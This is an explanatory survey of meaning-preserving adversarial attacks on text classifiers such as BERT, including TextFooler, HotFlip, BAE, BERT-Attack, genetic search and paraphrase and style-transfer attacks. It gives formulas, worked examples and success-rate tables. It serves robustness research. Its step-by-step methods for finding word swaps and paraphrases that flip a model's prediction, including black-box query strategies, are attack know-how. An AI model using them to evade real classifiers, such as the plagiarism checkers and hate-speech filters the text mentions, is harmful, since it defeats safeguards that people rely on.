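# Meaning-preserving adversarial changes to text: their effect on model accuracy and on fine-tuning

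## What counts as a meaning-preserving attack and how its effect is measured

A meaning-preserving adversarial change is a small rewording that keeps a text's meaning for a human reader but makes a language model give a wrong answer. Researchers study such changes to find weaknesses in models and to produce training data that might remove them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. A model trained to sort reviews into positive and negative correctly marks the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the same model mark it as positive.

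### The model under attack

The model in that example is a classifier, a function $F$ that assigns a text $x$ to one of a fixed set of classes. The correct class is the text's label. In the Yelp polarity dataset, a large collection of customer reviews, a review's label is negative if it has one or two stars and positive if it has four or five.

A classifier computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable class. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) writes this as $\hat{y} = \arg\max_y f_\theta(x)_y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of the chosen class is the confidence score. Rewording can change even a high-confidence prediction. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for running attacks, gives an example in which a classifier rates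 "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

Both of these classifiers started out as BERT, a language model whose base version has 110 million weights. Its developers pretrained it to fill in hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text. It can then be fine-tuned into a sentiment classifier, which means continuing the training from the pretrained weights on labelled reviews. Training lowers the loss, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Fine-tuning produces most of the classifiers that attackers target, and it is also the usual way of trying to repair them.

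### The formal definition

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. They require two things of an adversarial example $x'$ made from an original $x$:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

A meaning-preserving attack must change the model's prediction while keeping the similarity between the original and altered texts at or above a threshold $\epsilon$. Jin and colleagues compute similarity by turning each text into a vector with a separate neural network and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* applies the same idea with an upper limit on the distance between the texts, $d(x, x') \leq \epsilon$.

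The formula compares two outputs of the model without using the correct label, so attackers start from texts that the model classifies correctly and assume that the label still applies to the new version. The formula also relies on a similarity score, which is only a proxy for meaning. Jin and colleagues give an example in which both the assumption and the proxy fail. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running but not that a girl is running, although "kid" and "girl" are similar enough to appear in a synonym list.

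A stricter definition would catch this case. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, count two questions as equivalent only if each entails the other:

$$\mathrm{Eq}(q, q') = \mathrm{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \mathrm{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

"A girl is running" entails "a kid is running", but the reverse does not hold, so the pair fails the test. Sharma and colleagues apply this test to attacks on current large language models that answer questions from a supplied passage, and they look for answers that the passage does not support. They use a language model to judge entailment, which is too slow for the thousands of candidates that some attacks generate. For those attacks, they use a similarity threshold during the search and keep the entailment test for the final count.

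A change to a text can preserve its meaning perfectly and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, point to the reverse case in reading-comprehension tests, where researchers add a distracting sentence that changes the paragraph's content but not the answer to the question. For sentiment and topic classification, the tasks that most attacks target, preserving the meaning and preserving the label usually coincide.

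### Why text has no invisible change

The idea of an adversarial example came to NLP from image recognition, where the question of meaning hardly arises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute a change to an image as

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. Each change is too small to notice, but the effects add up across the image and change the classification. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that looks the same to the human eye after the change, but that the network no longer classifies as "panda". As long as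 $\epsilon$ is too small for the eye to detect, there is no need to check whether the picture still shows the same animal.

Text is made of separate symbols, so it can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and even a one-character edit is visible to a reader. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Turning "summer" into "winter" changes the meaning with four character substitutions, while turning "good" into "terrific" takes more edits and leaves a review about as favourable as before. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks on text are typically required to preserve meaning, even though the reader can perceive the change.

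Morris and colleagues sort the limits that attackers place on their edits into four kinds. They illustrate each kind with an edit that breaks it, made to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires of the new text | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | It means the same as the original | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
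| Grammaticality | It has no new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | It shares most of its characters with the original | A version that garbles "compare" and spells "summer's" as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | It looks unmodified to a reader | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

A common measure of overlap is edit distance, the minimum number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into the other. The edit distance between "film" and "films" is one. The "gonna" version keeps the meaning and the grammar but mixes two periods of English, since Shakespeare never used the word.

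The constraints on an attack depend on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated PDF doesn't need the text to look unaltered, because the readers know about the alteration and do not mind. Morris and colleagues therefore define an attack generally, by a goal $G(F, x')$, which is true when the attacker has succeeded, and constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each of which $x'$ must satisfy. For a classifier, the goal may be any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen class (a targeted attack). For a translation system, it may be to change every word of the output.

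How damaging an attack looks depends heavily on its constraints, so a success rate reported without them is nearly uninformative. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a film-review classifier by replacing words. They required each replacement to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules they could produce only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

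### Characters, words and sentences

Attacks also differ in the size of the unit they edit. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) distinguishes character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks.

The smallest edits change a single letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the Soweto township, and the classifier's label went from World news with 57% confidence to Science and Technology with 95% confidence. A reader takes "mooP" for a typo, and edits of this kind rarely alter the meaning. But they introduce misspellings, so attackers who use them give up on grammaticality.

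Word edits carry more risk of changing the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the review, so a classifier should change its prediction. A word-substitution attack, which replaces single words until the prediction changes, therefore needs explicit checks on meaning. A sequence-level attack rewrites a whole sentence or passage by paraphrasing it or changing its syntax or style. The result can read like ordinary prose but share few characters with the original, so edit distance is no longer useful. The attack's validity then depends on whether the rewrite is faithful to the original meaning, which is also the hardest thing to check automatically.

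### What the attacker can see

The victim model is the model an attacker tries to mislead. The attacker searches for adversarial changes differently depending on how much of the model they can inspect.

With full access, which researchers call the white-box setting, the attacker can compute gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate what replacing character $a$ by character $b$ at position $j$ of word $i$ would do to the loss:

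$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}}^{(b)} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}}^{(a)}$$

The attacker can compute this estimate for every possible replacement with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without gradients, the attacker would have to run the classifier separately for each replacement.

An attacker who sees only the model's scores submits texts and reads the probabilities it returns. TextFooler works this way. If an edit lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 80%, the attacker knows the edit helped, even though the predicted class hasn't changed.

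An attacker who sees only the model's labels can't tell whether an edit has brought the model closer to an error, because the label stays the same until it changes. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) therefore first replace randomly chosen words with synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the model errs. They then restore original words or try closer synonyms, keeping only versions that the model still gets wrong. In effect, this swaps the two halves of the formal definition, because the attack maximises similarity to the original on the condition that the model misclassifies the text.

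Papers use different terms for these settings. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) calls access to scores the soft-label black box and access to labels the hard-label black box. Sharma and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who sees logits, the raw numbers behind the probabilities, and "black-box" for one who sees only the generated text. Other attackers get no feedback from the victim. Some of them edit blindly, while others train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the same texts mislead the real target. Attackers who do get feedback usually need thousands of queries to the victim for a high success rate, according to *Learning to Attack* (2020), and a real service might well notice or refuse that many.

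### Measuring the damage

Four numbers describe the result of an attack on a classifier. Clean accuracy, $A$, is the share of original test texts that the model classifies correctly. After-attack accuracy, $A'$, is the model's accuracy on the same texts after the attacker has altered every text that the attack can make it misclassify. The attack success rate, $s$, is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that the model gets wrong. The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes.

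The first three are tied together. Texts that the model already got wrong need no attack and stay wrong. Of the texts it got right, a share $1 - s$ survives. So

$$A' = A \times (1 - s)$$

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each test set. On Yelp, their results table gives BERT a clean accuracy of 97.0% and an after-attack accuracy of 6.6%. In a sample of 1,000 reviews that means 970 correct answers before the attack and 66 after it. The attack turned 904 of 970 into errors, a success rate of 93.2%, which is also the figure that Morris and colleagues list for this attack, model and dataset. (The running text of Jin and colleagues has 95.6% and 6.8% instead, which would make it 92.9%.)

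The denominator of any reported success rate is worth checking. Dividing all 934 errors by all 1,000 reviews would barely change the result, to 93.4%. But if a model's accuracy falls from 70% on clean text to 35% under attack, the attack has succeeded on half of the texts it tried, while the model is wrong on 65% of the test set.

TextFooler changed 13.9% of the words in Yelp reviews, or about 21 words in a review of average length. The rate is lower in the "films" example (one word in ten) and the line about a winter's day (one in eight), so a low perturbation rate is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved.

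After-attack accuracy can overstate or understate a model's robustness to meaning-preserving changes. It may be too high because the attack missed some successful edits, which a better search under the same constraints could find. It may be too low if the constraints allow edits like "good" to "bad", since some of the counted errors are then correct readings of a text whose meaning has changed. The term "valid adversarial example" is best reserved for a perturbed text that misleads the model and that people judge to have kept its meaning.

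Three questions follow. The first is how much accuracy models lose, and how much of that loss remains when only valid examples count. The second is what a model learns from training on perturbed text. Training on a text that fools one classifier, with its label, could still help a model do better on unperturbed texts it has not seen, or it could add mostly noise. The third is what fine-tuning on perturbed texts with their original labels fixes. The answer depends a great deal on the test, because a fine-tuned model may do well on stored texts that were perturbed to fool its earlier version and still fail when the attacker reruns the search on the new weights.

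## How word-substitution attacks lower accuracy

TextFooler cuts a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from about 90% to about 14% by changing an average of 6% of the words in a review. The attack finds the words that most affect the prediction and replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms until the predicted class changes.

### TextFooler step by step

To find the influential words, the attacker deletes each word in turn and records how the model's probabilities move. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w_i}$ be the text without its $i$-th word. Jin and colleagues define the importance of that word as

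$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the prediction stays } Y \\ \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if it changes to } \bar Y \end{cases}$$

A word's importance score is usually the drop in the predicted class's probability when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the prediction to another class $\bar Y$, the score also includes the probability that $\bar Y$ gains. With only two classes, one class gains what the other loses, so the score is twice the drop. The attacker sorts the words by importance and removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

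The attacker then takes the most important word and collects up to 50 possible substitutes from a word embedding, a table that gives every word a vector. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which makes "good" and "bad" neighbours. TextFooler uses vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues report a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its substitute, but Morris and colleagues and *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) both list the attack's threshold as 0.5.

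Two filters shorten the list. The first removes every candidate whose part of speech differs from that of the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and removes it if the sentence's similarity score falls below a threshold. The attacker sends the remaining versions of the sentence to the victim model. If any of them changes the predicted class, the attacker picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct class, or the original word if no substitute lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

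This search is greedy because it takes the best swap available at each word and never undoes one. If the list of words runs out before the prediction changes, the attack fails on that text.

The following example uses invented numbers. A classifier rates "A moving story with superb acting" as positive with probability 0.96. Deleting the content words one at a time gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" (invented) | Importance |
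|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| moving | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| story | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "superb". Suppose its neighbours are "excellent", "magnificent", "wondrous", "sumptuous" and "superbly". The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly", and the sentence filter removes "sumptuous". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 with "excellent", 0.90 with "magnificent" and 0.64 with "wondrous". None of these changes the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability most, and turns to "moving". Replacing it with "touching" gives 0.59, "stirring" gives 0.44 and "shifting" gives 0.21. The last two change the label to "negative", and the attack picks "stirring" because that sentence is closer to the original. The result is "A stirring story with wondrous acting". The attack changed two of the six words and queried the model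 13 times: once for the original, six times for the deletions (it scores "a" and "with" before excluding them) and six times for the substitutes.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) reports the same stepwise fall in real attacks, giving the probability of the correct class after each swap. In a favourable film review, changing "great" to "smashing" lowered it from 96% to 50%, and then changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" lowered it to 16%. A single swap can also be enough to change the model's prediction. In a news report about the execution of a school "killer", changing that word to "slayer" lowered the probability of World news from 98% to under 2%, and the model classified the report as Sports.

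### How much accuracy BERT lost

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on several kinds of text. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains full-length reviews, and AG News contains short news items in four topics. SNLI tests entailment, where the model classifies a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither. Each success rate $s$ below follows from the accuracy before the attack, $A$, and after it, $A'$, by the formula $A' = A(1-s)$.

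| Test set | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Perturbation rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI (hypothesis altered) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |

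These results are from 2019, for a model that is tiny by current standards. They also describe a worst case, because the attacker searched for a damaging version of each text separately.

A longer text gives the attacker more words to choose from, so the attacker has to change a smaller share of them. The IMDB rate is about 13 words in an average review, and the MR rate is about three words in a sentence. An SNLI hypothesis is so short that one or two swaps are usually enough. Accuracy also depends on which of the two SNLI sentences the attacker edits. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler left BERT with an accuracy of 20.8% when the attacker altered the premise instead of the hypothesis.

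Older networks did worse than BERT. Jin and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network and an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. Both used pretrained word vectors but lacked BERT's pretraining on whole sentences. On IMDB, the attack changed even fewer words than it had for BERT, yet accuracy fell from just under 90% to 0.0% for the convolutional network and 0.3% for the LSTM. BERT's accuracy under attack was highest, at 19.3%, on a set of real and fake news articles. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model classify a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse.

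The number of queries an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. For BERT, it is between five and eight per word, with one used for the deletion test and the rest for trying substitutes.

### Why these words and not others

Much of the drop in accuracy depends on which words the attack replaces. Jin and colleagues reran the attack without the importance ranking, replacing randomly chosen words instead. They kept the share of changed words the same and still picked the substitutes that most worsened the model's predictions.

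| Test set | Clean accuracy | Random words replaced | Important words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

Replacing important words lowers accuracy on AG News by 82 points, compared with 13 for randomly chosen words. The gap is narrowest on SNLI, probably because a word picked at random from only eight is often an important one. Replacing words with arbitrary near-synonyms, without testing each one on the model, would presumably lower accuracy even less. Accuracy after an attack is therefore a poor guide to how well BERT handles ordinary differences in wording between writers.

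The rarity of the substitute words in the training data helps to explain why they work. Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, attacked it, and counted how often the original and substitute words occurred in the training texts. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed had a median of 736 occurrences, while the words it inserted had a median of 18. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. The model therefore had little chance to learn what the substitutes imply about a text's class.

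The substitutes are also associated with the wrong class more often than the original words. In AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed were relatively more frequent in the item's own class than in any other, compared with 25% of the words it added, which is the rate expected by chance with four classes. On Yelp, the share fell from 73% to 45%. Hauser and colleagues remark that such errors would be unsurprising in a model that merely counted words. BERT uses context, but its errors under attack still follow these word frequencies to a considerable degree.

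### Whether the same texts fool other models

Jin and colleagues tested the two older networks on IMDB reviews that had been altered until BERT misclassified them. The convolutional network still classified 84.1% of them correctly and the LSTM 85.1%, about five points below their accuracy on ordinary reviews. Most of the swaps had therefore exploited a weakness peculiar to the fine-tuned BERT model, rather than making the reviews confusing in themselves.

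Entailment examples transferred better. Hypotheses altered to fool BERT also lowered the accuracy of two other SNLI models, InferSent from 84.3% to 58.2% and ESIM from 86.5% to 54.6%. One possible reason is that swapping a word in an eight-word sentence is more likely to change the correct answer, as replacing "kid" with "girl" does, so some of the counted errors may not be errors.

Jin and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best to other models. On IMDB, the examples that did the most harm to another model were made against the LSTM, and they left the convolutional network with 74.9% accuracy. An attacker who can't query the real target can make many examples against a substitute model, but, at least with long texts, most of them fail on the target.

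### Scoring a swap with the gradient

For an attacker with full access to the model, the gradient can score word swaps just as it scores character swaps. Write $e(w)$ for the embedding vector of the current word $w$, $e(s)$ for that of a substitute $s$, and $\nabla_{e(w)} J$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. Replacing $w$ by $s$ moves the model's input by $e(s) - e(w)$, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

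$$\big(e(s) - e(w)\big) \cdot \nabla_{e(w)} J$$

The attacker computes this score for every permitted substitute at every position and chooses the substitute with the highest score. In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, let $e(w) = (1, 0)$ and let the gradient be $(-0.5, 2)$. A substitute at $(0.8, 0.3)$ moves the input by $(-0.2, 0.3)$ and scores $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$. Another at $(0.9, -0.2)$ moves it by $(-0.1, -0.2)$ and scores $0.05 - 0.4 = -0.35$. The second substitute is closer to the original word, but it would make the model more confident in the correct answer.

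This is the character-swap estimate of Ebrahimi and colleagues in another form. Their version takes the derivative of the loss with respect to a vector with a one for the symbol in use and zeros for all others. A word model multiplies that vector by its embedding table, so by the chain rule the derivative for word $s$ is $e(s) \cdot \nabla_{e(w)} J$, and subtracting the same term for $w$ gives the score above.

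The score doesn't measure whether a substitution preserves meaning. An attack guided only by the score would readily replace "good" with "bad", because that raises the loss a great deal. So when Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked whole words, they used only substitutes that passed their similarity and part-of-speech checks. *OutFlip* (2021) expresses the word version of their method as maximising the score subject to those two conditions.

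The score takes little computation, but it is based on a straight-line approximation of how the loss changes. That approximation is most accurate for tiny movements, and a word swap jumps to another word's vector. The effect of one swap can also depend on the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after every change and use a beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step instead of only the best one, as greedy search does. In their character-level experiments, beam search made the classifier err with at least 90% confidence on more than nine texts in ten, and greedy search did less well.

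Meng and Wattenhofer's results suggest how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker. Their attack takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It uses the weights to find the nearest point at which the classifier would change its answer, then chooses the synonym that moves the text's internal vector furthest in that direction. They compared it with PWWS, a 2019 attack that also draws on WordNet but uses only the model's probabilities. On IMDB, the success rate rose from 89% with PWWS to 96% with their attack against a convolutional network, and from 84% to 99% against a recurrent one. The gains on AG News were smaller, at less than one point against the convolutional network and seven points against the recurrent one.

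### Other sources of substitutes

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known genetic attack that preceded TextFooler. The attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text at once. To make each version, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms, and finds that word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, and substitutes whichever of those most raises the probability of the wrong class.

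If none of the 60 versions changes the model's prediction, the attack creates a new generation. It draws pairs of parents, favouring the more damaging versions, and builds a child from each pair by taking each word from either parent at random. It then swaps one more word in the child. The attack stops after 20 generations and may change at most 20% of the words in an IMDB review. Alzantot and colleagues report success on 97% of reviews against an LSTM, compared with 52% when they applied the same swaps greedily. Unlike TextFooler, this search can undo an unhelpful early swap, because a child may inherit the original word from its other parent.

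PWWS again handles words in order of importance. It measures a word's importance by replacing it with one outside the model's vocabulary and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. It takes substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence, and it doesn't check them further.

Two attacks from 2020 use BERT to generate the substitutes. BERT was pretrained to fill in hidden words, so it readily produces words that fit a context. Garg and Ramakrishnan's *BAE* (2020) hides each important word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions. Some of these can change the meaning, since "bad" fits the gap in "the food was good" as well as "good" does, so BAE filters them by part of speech and by sentence similarity, with a threshold of 0.8. On MR, this lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler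 lowered it to 30.7% in the same experiment. When BAE could also insert new words next to the important ones, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

BERT-Attack, developed by Li and colleagues, uses BERT to suggest replacements for a word without hiding that word from the model. They point out that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as fluently. The attack generates suggestions for the whole text in a single pass, and for sentiment tasks it removes known antonyms. It lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and it used 454 queries per review, compared with TextFooler's 1,134. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 45.7% under the genetic attack, but that figure is based on only 50 reviews.

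Hauser and colleagues ran four of the five attacks on the same BERT models. They used 1,000 test texts from each dataset and limited the Yelp reviews to those with fewer than 80 words. The settings in the table come from their paper, except those for the genetic attack, which come from its original paper.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Search | Main constraints | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
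|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | Greedy, by importance | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | Greedy, by importance | None beyond the synonym list | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT, word visible | Greedy, by importance | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 93.5% |
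| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT, word hidden | Greedy, by importance | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |
| Genetic attack | 8 neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | Population of 60 | Limit on word distance, language-model filter, at most 20% of words changed | Not tested | Not tested |

### Better search or looser rules

BAE and BERT-Attack are similar attacks, yet BERT-Attack succeeds more than five times as often on AG News. The most obvious difference is the sentence-similarity threshold, which is 0.936 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-Attack. Hauser and colleagues required every substitute to have a word similarity of at least 0.5, a rule TextFooler already follows. With this rule, PWWS's success rate on AG News fell from 65.0% to 16.4%, BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's to 0.3%.

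TextFooler kept its 85.0%, partly because it draws its substitutes from the same embedding that this rule uses. It also benefits because its sentence filter compares the text after each swap with the previous version, not with the original, so every step can pass while the text drifts further from the original. When Hauser and colleagues made the filter compare with the original each time, keeping the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp. The unmodified filter hardly restrained the attack, which fits Jin and colleagues' finding that removing it lowered BERT's after-attack accuracy on IMDB only from 13.6% to 11.2%.

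TextFooler's reported lead over the genetic attack also comes from an uneven comparison. Jin and colleagues list success rates on IMDB of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack, and on SNLI of 95.8% and 70.0%. The SNLI comparison is especially uneven because Alzantot and colleagues had attacked a different model and counted only changes from entailment to contradiction or the reverse, whereas any wrong answer counted as a success for TextFooler. The constraints also differed. Morris and colleagues give the word-similarity threshold as 0.75 for the genetic attack and 0.5 for TextFooler.

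To separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran the genetic search and TextFooler's greedy search against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences under identical constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the sentences and the greedy search on 91.1%. With much stricter constraints on similarity and grammar, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate by about 80 points, while changing the search method moved it by at most four. Since the genetic search was slightly better both times, TextFooler's lead must have come from its looser constraints. The greedy search was faster, however, needing 77 queries per sentence under the looser constraints compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

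## How attacks on whole sentences and on translation models work

Unlike a word-substitution attack, a sequence-level attack can move a clause to the front, turn a statement into a question or rewrite a film review in the style of the Bible. This gives the attacker many more versions to try and many more ways to change the meaning by accident. The classifier results below date from 2018 to 2024 and concern small models, so they are historical.

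### Rewriting the syntax

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to paraphrase a sentence using a given syntactic structure. They created over 50 million training pairs by back-translation, using a translation system to turn the Czech side of a Czech–English corpus into English and pairing each output with the English sentence already in the corpus. They then parsed both sentences in each pair and trained the network to generate one from the other, given the parse of the sentence to be generated.

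An attacker has no full parse for a sentence that doesn't exist yet, so they supply a template, which is the top two levels of a parse tree. For "She drove home." the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse, and the paraphraser fills in the words. With a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a sentiment classifier got the new version wrong. An unsuitable template gives nonsense, as when one turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". To remove such outputs, Iyyer and colleagues discard paraphrases that score below 0.5 for overlap with the original in short word sequences or below 0.7 for similarity between the two sentence vectors.

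Iyyer and colleagues' attack generates paraphrases from ten templates, without using the victim's scores to guide the rewriting, and succeeds if the victim misclassifies any of them. Against an LSTM, it broke 41.8% of held-out film-review sentences and 33.8% of entailment pairs. The first figure is about twice that for plain back-translation, and the second is about two thirds higher. They report broken examples instead of accuracy. Since clean test accuracies were 83.1% and 82.1%, accuracy under attack would be about 41% and 48% if they divided by all examples, or 48% and 54% if they divided by the correctly classified ones.

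### Rules mined from back-translation

Much smaller rewordings can also mislead a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for changes that ordinary users might make, such as "What's" for "What is". They translate a sentence $x$ into French and Portuguese and back again, and use the translation models to estimate the probability $P(x' \mid x)$ that it returns as $x'$. The similarity score is

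$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

Dividing by the probability of the original sentence makes scores comparable between sentences. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets only a small share of the probability. Suppose one sentence comes back unchanged with probability 0.02 and as a particular paraphrase with probability 0.01. For another sentence, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Both paraphrases score 0.5, although the second is 20 times as probable as the first. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements to set the threshold at 0.0008, so a paraphrase passes if it is at least 1/1,250 as probable as the original.

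The attacker tries paraphrases on the victim model until one changes its prediction, then generalises the change into search-and-replace rules. For example, if changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes the prediction, the candidate rules might replace "What" with "Which" everywhere or only before a noun. A filter drops any rule that fails to preserve meaning at least 90% of the time. This removes the rule that applies everywhere, because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". A greedy algorithm then picks the rules that together cause the most errors, giving more weight to closer paraphrases, and a person checks the result.

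A single rule of this kind has a modest effect. Doubling the question mark made a reading-comprehension model wrong on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Changing "color" to "colour" made a model that answers questions about pictures wrong on 2.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and four rules together changed more than 10% of that model's predictions. Because a fixed rule isn't tailored to each text, these figures are closer than TextFooler's to the effect of everyday variation in wording.

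Searching for a paraphrase of each text separately does more damage. Ribeiro and colleagues sampled 100 correctly classified inputs per task and asked at least ten people to rate each paraphrase that changed the model's answer. The automatic method found a paraphrase that raters accepted as equivalent in 36% of trials on questions about pictures and 26% on sentiment. When a person chose from the method's five best candidates, the shares rose to 45% and 33%. Counting only accepted paraphrases, the automatic attack would lower accuracy from 55.6% to roughly 36% on picture questions and from 77.9% to roughly 58% on sentiment.

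### Rewriting the style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced StyleAdv, which rewrites a text in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. It uses an existing style-transfer system built from GPT-2, an early text-generating model. One copy of the model paraphrases the sentence into neutral wording, and another, fine-tuned for the chosen style, rewrites the paraphrase. The attacker submits the rewrites to the victim model and, if several mislead it, keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If none misleads it, the attacker generates new rewrites with a new random seed, up to a limit of 50 queries.

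StyleAdv succeeded on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that BERT had classified correctly. By the formula $A' = A(1-s)$, that lowers accuracy from 91.7% to 7.8%. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 38.0% on AG News and from 92.4% to 45.0% on a hate-speech dataset. With the same query limit, Iyyer and colleagues' syntax attack succeeded on 52.8% of the film-review sentences but only 6.6% of the hate-speech texts. Qi and colleagues suspect that abusive words mostly determine how the classifier labels hate-speech texts, and that these words are hard to replace by paraphrasing.

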